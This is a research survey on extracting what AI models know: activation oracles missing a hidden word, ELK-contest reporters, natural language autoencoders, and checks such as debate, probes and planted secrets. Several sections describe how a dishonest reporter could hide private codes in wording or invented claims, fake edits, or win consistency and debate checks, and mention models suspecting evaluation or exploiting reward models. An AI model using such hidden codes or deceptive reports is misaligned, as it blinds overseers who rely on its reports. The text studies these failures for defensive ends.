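### Is the word still inside the oracle?

An oracle could fail because it never picked up the word from the activations, or because it picked up the word but did not write it. Bersia and Gaintseva looked inside the oracles to find out which had happened.

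They first trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words the target was hiding. Near the end of the network, probes on the same-word oracles were correct about 93% of the time for hints, compared with 94% for the base oracle and 20% for chance. By this measure, the oracles had lost almost no information about the word.

Two features of the test weaken this evidence. The probe averaged activations over the text the oracle was writing, so it may partly have recognised the wording of the answer. If the oracle writes "tree", for example, that is a strong clue to which of the five words is hidden. Also, only two targets had each word, and examples from both appeared in training and testing. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise individual targets, which might explain its near-perfect accuracy on neutral replies. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge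 this problem for similar probes on the targets themselves.

They then applied LogitLens, a technique that passes an internal activation through the model's output layer to see which words it makes most likely. For hints from the cooperative leaf target, "leaf" typically ranked about third among some 152,000 possible tokens near the end of the base oracle's network, but about 8,800th in the leaf oracle. The gap between the two types of oracle was small in the early layers and grew sharply in the later ones. The word may therefore have been inside the oracle in a form that a probe could find but that would not lead the oracle to write it.

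The most direct evidence comes from partly undoing the oracles' training. Each oracle is the original Qwen3-8B with small added weights in all 36 layers. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the added weights from six layers at a time and measured the probability of the hidden word. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised that probability for every word, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag", it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the base oracle's 0.76. Removing weights cannot add information about a target's secret, so the oracle must already have had enough information to name the word much more often than it did.

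This shows that the added weights in those layers interfered with the answer, but not that they interfered with only one word. Bersia and Gaintseva tested each oracle only on its own word, with 20 samples per word. Removing those weights might also have helped with other words, by repairing some of the general damage. They also say they have not identified the exact computation that suppresses the word.

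### How training could teach an omission

Bersia and Gaintseva have better evidence for where the word is lost than for why. They kept the training questions and answers the same for all oracles, so the difference must come from the activations. They suggest that an oracle can learn to ignore something that is always present, but they did not test this directly.

One plausible explanation is that training teaches the oracle to suppress the secret word. Suppose the leaf target's activations contain a trace of "leaf" whatever text the target is processing. In training, the oracle might have to say whether a film review is positive, or predict the next few words of a news story. "Leaf" is almost never the right answer, so training corrects the oracle whenever the trace makes it slightly more likely to write "leaf". After many such corrections, the oracle suppresses the trace, even when someone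 asks for the secret word.

If this is right, training each oracle on activations from many targets with different words should weaken the blind spot, since no single word would always be present. Adding questions to which the hidden word is the correct answer should help even more. Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that future work vary the number of concepts in training.

This mechanism does not require the oracles to intend to hide the word. They started from the original Qwen3-8B, so they could not have inherited such an intention from the Taboo targets, and their training never rewarded them for keeping the word from an auditor.

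### How far the blind spot extends

The experiment used one small model, five common words and one method of fine-tuning. A secret word is a convenient test because an answer is either right or wrong. But a hidden goal might affect activations in a more complicated way and be harder to suppress, and it might also be harder for an oracle to name.

The effect was also much weaker for strict targets. When these targets were trained only on Taboo data and asked for a hint, the base oracle found the word in 44% of cases, oracles built from targets with a different word in 39%, and oracles built from targets with the same word in 37%. For "wave", the same-word oracle did slightly better than the other oracles built from Taboo targets. The evidence for the blind spot is therefore strong only for cooperative targets.

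The oracles showed a different weakness with strict targets. When someone demanded the word and these targets refused, no oracle named it in any test on targets trained only on Taboo data. Even the base oracle failed, though there was no special reason to expect it to. Probes on the targets' activations could still tell the words apart almost perfectly, although they too may have been identifying the particular targets. An auditor would especially want an oracle to work when a model refuses to reveal a secret.

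Auditors may also have to train an oracle on a model that already has the property they are looking for. Bersia and Gaintseva trained their base oracle on a version of the model from before it learned the word, and this oracle was the most reliable for cooperative targets. Developers who suspect that a problem arose during fine-tuning can do the same if they kept the earlier version. If the property arose during the model's original training, there may be no earlier version that is both free of it and similar enough to use.

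## Does training without human labels make an extractor honest?

When people supply the training answers, a human simulator, which only repeats what people believe, can get a perfect score. Developers could instead remove people from the scoring and reward a reporter when its report is useful to another model. A human simulator would then lose reward whenever the other model needed information that people didn't have.

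### Reports that another model has to use

The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 attracted 197 proposals. The most popular idea among the prize-winners was to give the reporter's answers to an auxiliary model, which uses them for some task, and to base the reporter's reward on how well the auxiliary model does. In the most common version, the auxiliary model guesses the predictor's activations. In other versions, it predicts later observations, or tries to tamper with sensors or defend them.

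Suppose two plans for the SmartVault end with the same picture, but the diamond is safe in only one of them. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, which doesn't help the auxiliary model infer which activations the predictor had. A direct translator gives different answers, so it should receive a higher reward.

Some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers. It picks a random world that fits the footage and answers as if that world were real. This strategy earns less reward if another model has to use the answers and lacks the computing power to work back from the random choices to the activations.

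One prize-winning design splits the predictor in two. The first half processes the footage and answers questions about it, and the second half must predict the rest of the footage from those answers alone. If good predictions sometimes require more understanding than people have, the predictions will get worse when the first half answers as a person would.

### Twenty choices that nobody notices

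The simplest way to defeat all these proposals is a private code in the wording of the reports. A reporter can say "the diamond is in the vault" or "the vault contains the diamond". Both are equally true, so the choice between them is free and can carry one bit. A report with *k* such choices can carry 2ᵏ different messages. With twenty choices, that is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

so the wording alone can single out one of about a million activations. To a person, all million versions of the report mean the same thing.

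The reporter can also put a code into its answers to questions that people cannot check. Suppose the true answer to such a question is "yes" in 99% of cases. An honest answer then carries, on average,

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

If the reporter uses "yes" and "no" equally often as a code, regardless of the truth, each answer carries one full bit of information, about twelve times as much as a truthful answer. Rewarding usefulness could therefore favour false answers over true ones. The Alignment Research Center thought that reporters would essentially always be able to pass information in code like this, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that such codes could defeat.

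To address this, entrants suggested that developers remove variation in wording or ask only questions with a few possible answers. They also suggested requiring answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter can't make up each one separately.

Another suggestion was to penalise long or unpredictable answers. A limit on length leaves less room for both a code and the truth, so a system that depends on the answers may predict less accurately. The loss of accuracy could be small if a short summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, is enough for a good prediction. A penalty on unpredictability (entropy) assumes that coded answers vary more than true ones, as they do in the example above. But if the true answer is "yes" in half of all cases, honest and coded answers are equally unpredictable, and the penalty can't separate them.

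A more sophisticated code survives all of this. The reporter encodes its message by choosing a complete world that fits everything people can see, then answers every question as if that world were real. For example, it could encode information in what it says about the far side of the moon, since nothing else depends on those answers. Developers can avoid such irrelevant questions, but the reporter has the same freedom on questions that matter if people cannot rule out tampering. The footage then leaves many details open, including whether tampering occurred, so the reporter could use "someone tampered with the camera" as a symbol in its code, whether or not anyone did.

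The Alignment Research Center regarded the use of this code as a further pessimistic assumption, because the encoding might take too much computation. It awarded prizes to proposals that only this code could defeat. So the contest showed that a reporter could score well by using a code, but not that training would produce such a reporter.

### How a natural language autoencoder trains

Researchers can now look for such codes in natural language autoencoders, which closely resemble the contest's most common proposal. The verbaliser acts as the reporter, and the reconstructor is an auxiliary model that guesses activations. Training minimises the average of

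|*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

where *h* is an activation, *z* is the text that the verbaliser writes about it, and *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from the text.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained. This fraction is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect.

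The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. A plain copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, because it has never been given one before. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a piece of text stops. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. After this training, the fraction of variance explained is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

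The two parts then train together without summaries. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those that help the reconstructor get closest to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries. The finished autoencoders explain between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

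This process uses no human labels, but its summaries are another model's guesses, made from the text alone, about what the target might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their instructions to Claude are deliberately leading and inevitably introduce unknown biases. If Claude's guesses resemble what a person would guess, the verbaliser starts out behaving somewhat like a human simulator, and only the later training can correct this.

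The researchers also say that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They do claim that descriptions become more informative during training and help with audits. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They could check those examples without relying on the autoencoder.

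### Have autoencoders developed private codes?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by changing the wording of descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French should destroy a code based on wording. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the description to two or three sentences made it much worse, but these changes also removed ordinary information.

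The preparation with summaries seems to matter a great deal. In early experiments without it, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a code, though they haven't seen it happen.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar test on one released autoencoder. A model not involved in the training rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning. Performance fell by only 2.1% of the difference between using the right description and using one for another activation.

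All these tests target codes in the wording, so they would not detect a code in the content, like the one that defeated the better contest proposals. If a verbaliser used different invented names for different kinds of activation, the code would survive a paraphrase or a French translation because the names would stay the same.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. For one of them, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false, although it didn't always succeed. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in the finished descriptions fitted the text.

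| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained before joint training | Variance explained after | Claims that fit the text before joint training | Claims that fit the text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An autoencoder whose claims were almost all false reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Zhang and Turner suggest that the false claims may follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn, in which case their content would act as a code. They also give a simpler explanation. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word accounts for much of the reconstruction. An autoencoder they trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the end of the text, still explained 0.67 of the variance. The false claims may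 therefore have carried very little information about the activations.

Joint training removed useless text. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up some of the 150 tokens allowed. Training is less likely to remove false claims that differ from one activation to the next, because they might help with reconstruction.

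A more direct test would be to give one verbaliser's descriptions to a reconstructor trained with a different verbaliser. The reconstructor should still be able to use ordinary English, but not a private convention. The closest available evidence covers only verbalisers. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* describes an experiment on 45 directions in a Qwen model's activations, picked out by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into recurring components). After a linear conversion, a verbaliser trained for a Gemma model described these directions. Its descriptions were closer to the Qwen verbaliser's than its descriptions of random directions were. This suggests that the two verbalisers share much of their language, but the descriptions could still contain hidden information. Two verbalisers that learned from similar summaries could write similar descriptions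 while their reconstructors learned different conventions.

### Better reconstruction with more invented detail

The evidence for confabulation is much stronger than the evidence for private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. Zhang and Turner report that, in the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes fitted the text, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about details.

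In smaller open models, confabulation increased with training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated Anthropic's procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose, and so did the number of writing defects. An index combining the two correlated with the variance explained at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't establish that better reconstruction causes confabulation, but they do contradict the hope that better reconstruction would eliminate it.

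The descriptions also became more informative. The researchers gave a judge a description of a text such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and asked who lent the book. They compared this answer with the judge's answer when given a description of "Bob lent Alice a book". The advantage of the right description roughly doubled early in training, so the descriptions were conveying specific facts and not just the general subject. With descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released, a judge could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported or contradicted.

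One of their examples suggests how both can happen at once. In the source text, Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description includes several wrong names, such as "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", but they correctly convey that the text is about someone's real name, and some sound a little like the right one. A reconstructor could well get closer to the activation with such a name than with no name.

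Checking claims against the source text can penalise correct reports of latent knowledge. If a verbaliser reported that the picture of the diamond was false, and nothing in the visible footage supported this, the judge would count the claim as unsupported. Some of the claims that Lek and colleagues count against the descriptions might therefore be correct reports of what the model represents. This is unlikely to explain the invented names, though, and users can't easily tell correct reports from inventions.

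### A reward for ruling things out

Lek and colleagues also found a kind of true information that the usual reward ignores. Suppose activations have length 1 and point right, left, up or down, each with equal probability. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess *u*, also of length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that the description leaves open, the expected error is

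2 − 2 μ·*u*

and the best possible guess reduces this to 2 − 2|μ|. Right and left average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The best error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and the verbaliser earns nothing for saying something true and useful.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, which the reconstructor has to remove. If the blurred activation lies about midway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to determine that the original was right. The reward adds up this benefit over many levels of noise. In the example, the reward is about log 2, or one bit, as it should be for a description that eliminates half the possibilities.

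The table compares the two methods at the end of training. The first results column gives a judge's average accuracy on 12 kinds of question about the source text, which the judge answers using only the description.

| Model | Training method | Questions about the text answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
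| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the useful information and made fewer invented claims, although its descriptions were somewhat worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a request. It mostly kept confabulation from rising above its level at the start of joint training, and even in the best case three in five claims had no support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward still favours whatever helps to predict the activation, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Flow-NLA also seems to offer no protection against private codes, because a coded message would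 help remove noise just as a true statement would, and might even earn a reward for information that the usual method ignores.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of 50 training steps, in which a language model acting as a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. Claims about the text became much more accurate, and most other abilities did not suffer. But when they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a verbaliser can avoid false claims by saying very little. The judge can also check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model believes or intends, so developers still face the labelling problem they had hoped to avoid.

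### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description could be wrong about what the activation does in the model even if every claim it makes about the text were correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A library's catalogue number similarly picks out a single book without describing its contents.

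They contrast this with checking an explanation by intervention. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misunderstood the feature, the answer would probably not have changed that way. With an autoencoder, the only check during training is whether the reconstructor can use the description, and the reconstructor learned to read descriptions from the same verbaliser.

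Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run interventions after training. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and a description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number.

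Šekrst and Geld accept that these results causally link the activation to the model's choice, but they doubt that the activation must therefore be a belief about rewards. The added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to an instruction saying that even numbers lose points. They raise the same doubt about reports that a model believes it is in a test. Such reports became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, but this would also have happened if the activation only tracked how artificial a prompt looked.

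This objection is a convincing reason not to treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is right. It matters less when researchers use descriptions only to suggest what to look for, as they did with the faulty Russian examples.

The monitorability study tried to measure the gap between identifying and describing. It notes that training scores a description against one activation but doesn't test which of several competing accounts is true, which an overseer has to determine. The experiment used the autoencoder's reconstructor to test which of two accounts better matched an activation. This test is generous because the reconstructor's output could be compared with the real activation, which no human overseer could interpret.

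The reconstructor ranked the right account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons (40 conversations with eight rivals each). When the rival differed from the right account by only one false claim, the reconstructor ranked the right account higher 60.2% of the time. This was only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, based on 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

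However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* treats the verbaliser's description as the true account and creates the rival account by adding a detail absent from the conversation. Verbalisers invent many details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards chance. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one autoencoder and covers only claims about the conversation. Claims about the model's own reasoning, which matter more for oversight, may be harder still to judge.

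### What a good reconstruction can leave out

An accurate description can also leave out the one fact people need. In the extreme case, the verbaliser copies the input text. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's first layers, so given the exact text it could recompute the activation, including any information the model had inferred but not stated. In the SmartVault, an exact description of the footage and the planned actions might let the reconstructor infer that the diamond was gone. The description would get an excellent score even though it told a person only what they could already see.

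A report limited to what people can see might help the other model a great deal if that model can draw the same conclusions as the predictor. This undermines the original reason for rewarding usefulness, which was that such a report would not help enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalisers sometimes quote the text word for word. The verbalisers cannot copy a whole text in this setup, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the texts are longer, but the researchers think stronger training could make copying a bigger problem.

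Ordinary omissions can also have almost no effect on the score. Suppose the fact that the diamond is gone accounts for 0.1% (an invented figure) of the variance in the predictor's activations. A description that leaves it out loses at most about 0.001 of the score, and the verbaliser may gain more by using those words to identify the last word of the text precisely. The reward depends on how much a fact changes the activation, regardless of how much it matters to people. A fact can also be missing because the reconstruction is imperfect, since even the best autoencoders leave at least a fifth of the variance unexplained.

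Bazzani and Mossing found evidence that training can remove useful information from an extractor's descriptions. In 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, every ability they tested improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming the method the model might be using to solve a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written. The researchers suggest that information more useful for reconstruction replaced information that was less useful. Where a score never improved after the early steps, they think the information may instead have been missing from the activations.

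What a description mentions can also depend on which layer of the network the activation comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested auditing agents on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. With an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network, agents could discover this motive without searching the training data. Descriptions from autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits of the model, but not reward models. The agents' success with the earlier layer needs some caution, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation and may have drawn partly on what it had learned from the training documents.

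In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was in a safety evaluation, but the autoencoder's descriptions of activations beside those words did not mention the suspicion. If an autoencoder can miss a thought that the model has just written down, finding no hidden thought in its descriptions is weak evidence that there isn't one.

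## Which checks work without trusting the extractor?

People can sometimes rely on an answer from a machine they do not trust at all. Suppose a company rents a computer to multiply two large matrices, *A* and *B*, and the computer returns a matrix *C*. The computer may be faulty, or someone may have programmed it to cheat. Recomputing *AB* would make the rental pointless, but Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check in 1977. The company chooses a vector *r* with random entries of 0 or 1 and tests whether

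*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The two sides always agree if *C* is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. A wrong entry of *C* affects the comparison only when the matching entry of *r* is 1. Other errors in the same row might cancel it out, but the row's total error cannot be zero both with and without it, so at least one of the two choices for that entry of *r* exposes the mistake.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer gives 51 as the last entry.

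| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Does the check catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

If the company repeats the check twenty times with new random vectors, a false *C* passes every round with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds of checking take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute *AB* by the usual method.

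### What soundness requires

A check is sound if a false claim has at most a small, known probability of passing, no matter what the machine making the claim does. In the matrix example, that probability depends only on the company's own random choices. The company therefore does not need to know whether the computer has aims or is aligned.

This works because the company has *A* and *B* and an exact definition of the right answer. The computer must also commit to *C* before it receives *r*. If the computer could predict that the company would use only (1, 0), it could put any errors in the second column without being detected.

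The vault's owners cannot check the claim "the predictor knows that someone tampered with the camera" in the same way. They have the predictor's weights and activations, which correspond to *A* and *B*, so they can check any claim about the arithmetic, such as whether the 38th variable equals the 187th. But they have no equation that defines which activations amount to knowing about tampering, and more computing power would not supply one. If they had such an equation, an untrusted extractor could still save them work, because checking an answer might take much less computation than finding it.

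A practical check therefore tests a substitute for the claim, such as whether a probe agrees with it. Even if that check is sound, the substitute may not match what the predictor knows.

### Two debaters and a judge

Interactive proofs extend the idea behind the matrix check. A weak verifier questions a more powerful prover and can confirm answers it could not compute itself. Building on this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. If one debater wrongly claims that *C* is correct, the other can point to a wrong entry. The judge then computes only that entry, which takes 1,000 multiplications for the large matrices above, and does not have to trust either debater.

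This requires the honest debater to find the mistake. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent that by splitting a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can tell which one is wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to challenge one step and can only guess, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

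In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win against an opponent with vastly more. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments directly. One debater breaks the claim into steps, and the other assigns each step a probability instead of having to name the false one. In the example, the second debater could give every step a 0.1% chance of being false, and these small doubts would add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The first debater must then pick a probability to dispute, which is difficult if it does not know where the flaw is either. The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the steps' probabilities do not change the conclusion much.

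Debate can therefore reduce a long dispute to a short one, but the judge still has to settle what remains. Two debaters who can both read the predictor might narrow their disagreement to whether a certain variable represents tampering. The owners could look up the variable's value, but they couldn't calculate what it means. Debate should help most when people could recognise the decisive fact once someone pointed it out, such as a cable that leads from the camera to a video player. It helps much less when the false image depends on a physical effect that nobody knows about.

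### Comparing answers across inputs

Developers can also run the predictor on many inputs and look for inconsistent answers from the reporter. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two cases with nearly identical actions and footage, where tampering is obvious in only one. For example, a thief might put the same screen in front of the camera in both cases, but its edge is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, it is probably reporting what people can see.

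A human simulator is vulnerable to this check because it treats every input separately. Like the rented computer, it has to commit to its answers without information about how developers will compare them. With 1,000 inputs, developers can choose from 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. The hope is that keeping false answers consistent across so many combinations would be harder than answering truthfully.

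But a reporter can learn to play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game", perhaps with little computation. They suspect that there is always a way to win it dishonestly, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. People choosing between consistent stories also rely on other considerations, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before.

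The matrix equation excludes every wrong *C*, but many false accounts can pass a consistency check. A reporter could give matching answers about the two similar cases by denying that a certain device ever affects cameras. An oracle that has learned never to name a hidden word would also pass, because it leaves the word out every time. Some oracles learned to do this after training on models that were hiding a word.

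### Editing the predictor and asking again

In his prize-winning entry to the Alignment Research Center's contest, Abram Demski tries to give people knowledge that a human simulator does not expect them to have. People start with a case in which the diamond clearly stays in the vault. They ask the reporter for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that would make the reporter answer "stolen", and they can require the predicted footage to stay the same. They then make the change, reset the reporter to erase its memory of the request, and ask it about the edited state.

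The people asking now have reason to believe that the edited state contains a theft, although the footage shows none. The reporter isn't told that they have this information. If it answers by predicting what someone watching the footage would believe, it will answer that the diamond is safe, and they can reject the reporter. Having a trusted person operate the vault gives a similar advantage, but only for thefts that a person can carry out. An edit could in principle create a theft that nobody could stage or understand.

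A pure human simulator's answers depend only on the footage and the actions, so an edit that preserves both cannot change them.

A more sophisticated reporter can cheat because it supplies the edit. It could hide a message in the predictor's state that means "answer as if there had been a theft" and look for that message after the reset. The edited state would not have to represent a theft. Developers could add random noise to erase such messages, but a reporter could write the same message in many places. Noise might even harm a direct translator more, because its answers should change if the noise changes what the predictor represents.

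Developers could also limit the size of the edit to leave less room for repeated messages. But if the predictor spreads its representation of the diamond over thousands of variables, an honest edit has to change them all, and the limit might rule out the honest edit while still allowing a message. Developers could instead have one reporter make the edit and a different one answer the questions. This should help unless the two have learned the same code, which is a real possibility if they are trained the same way.

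Researchers can avoid depending on the reporter by making the edit themselves. They might record activations from a run in which a thief takes the diamond in full view, then copy them into a run in which nothing happens. They would then know where the edit came from, but they could do this only for thefts they already recognise.

### Checking each claim with a fresh probe

Researchers can also check a report's claims one by one. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for natural language autoencoders, whose training scores only the whole description. He changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the effect on the reconstructed activation. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that the activations were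 known to encode.

Dingeto also looked for private codes in small models trained on invented stories, where he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. He then replaced it with one that had never seen the verbaliser's descriptions. For facts where a code had developed, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, true claims would have lost their effect too. This is much stronger evidence for private codes than paraphrasing tests have provided in larger models, but the stories followed fixed templates with few possible words.

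Dingeto used the same stories to check the verbaliser's claims directly. Each story gives a name, a place and an object before the point where he read the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. The activation therefore cannot contain the activity or the ending, but the verbaliser still generates confident claims about both. Dingeto trained a new linear probe for each kind of fact and flagged a claim if the probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence.

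The retrained target in the table is a model trained with an extra objective that keeps chosen facts easy for a linear probe to read.

| Target model | Facts claimed | Claims | False claims | False claims flagged | Claims the probes could not judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Name, place, object | 1,200 | 733 | 27 | 63% |
| Ordinary | Activity, ending | 800 | 698 | 0 | 100% |
| Retrained | Name, place, object | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
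| Retrained | Activity, ending | 800 | 706 | 0 | 100% |

Every flag was correct, but on the ordinary target the check caught fewer than 4% of the false claims about the name, place and object. An auditor who treated unflagged claims as verified would have accepted 706 false ones. Retraining the target fixed this for the chosen facts, because a new verbaliser then reported them correctly and the probes could confirm every claim. Retraining did not help with claims about the activity and the ending, which no reading of the activation can confirm or refute.

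A more realistic test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and the chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. After retraining, the probe flagged 93% of the verbaliser's false claims, and 87% of its flags were correct. It still worked when an adversary replaced true words in the report with false ones that barely affected the reconstruction score. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 on the retrained model and 0.508, about chance, on the ordinary one. Retraining gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

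The improvement also faded when Dingeto continued training the model without the extra objective. The probes' average scores on the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and approached the ordinary model's level of 0.78 by step 2,000. Applying the objective at every tenth step preserved much of the improvement.

This check replaces trust in a language model with trust in a linear probe, which is an improvement if the worry is deception. It still needs correct labels, which word counts provide automatically but which the vault's owners don't have. The probe also shows only that the activation contains a fact. When Dingeto altered the activation at the point he was reading, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so the model may not have been using the facts he had made readable.

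### What the report leaves out

Checking the verbaliser's claims with a probe can catch false claims, but not omissions. On Pythia-160M, the retrained model's verbaliser mentioned only 29% of the chosen words that had appeared in the text, compared with 7% for the ordinary model.

Researchers could also use the probes to look for omissions, by listing every fact that a probe detects but the report leaves out. This would catch omitted words only if they belong to the chosen set. To find other omissions, an auditor would first need a suitable probe, and would then have less need for the extractor.

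A fixed set of questions helps in a similar way. If the extractor must answer "Has anyone tampered with the camera?", it can't hide tampering by leaving it out. It would have to give a false "no", which a consistency test or a probe might catch. But fixed questions may miss something that an open-ended report might have mentioned. The matrix check avoids this difficulty because the company knows in advance exactly which entries *C* must contain, whereas nobody has a similar list of everything a predictor knows.

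### Planting the answer

Tests with planted secrets can detect omissions as well as false claims. The researchers know the answer, so an empty report counts as a failure.

A good result is stronger evidence when the test includes more secrets. An extractor that misses 13.9% of such secrets would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20 in a test. The test would need about 300 secrets for an extractor with a 1% miss rate to have the same 5% chance of a perfect score. These calculations assume that the test secrets are independent and that real secrets resemble them.

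It is doubtful that a planted secret resembles a goal that emerged in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a secret with a short period of extra training on examples that all concern it, which may leave an unusually strong trace in the activations. A goal that emerged over months of ordinary training might leave a weaker trace, or one mixed with many useful abilities. A planted secret could also be harder to find than such a goal, if the model rarely uses the secret but the goal guides everything it does.

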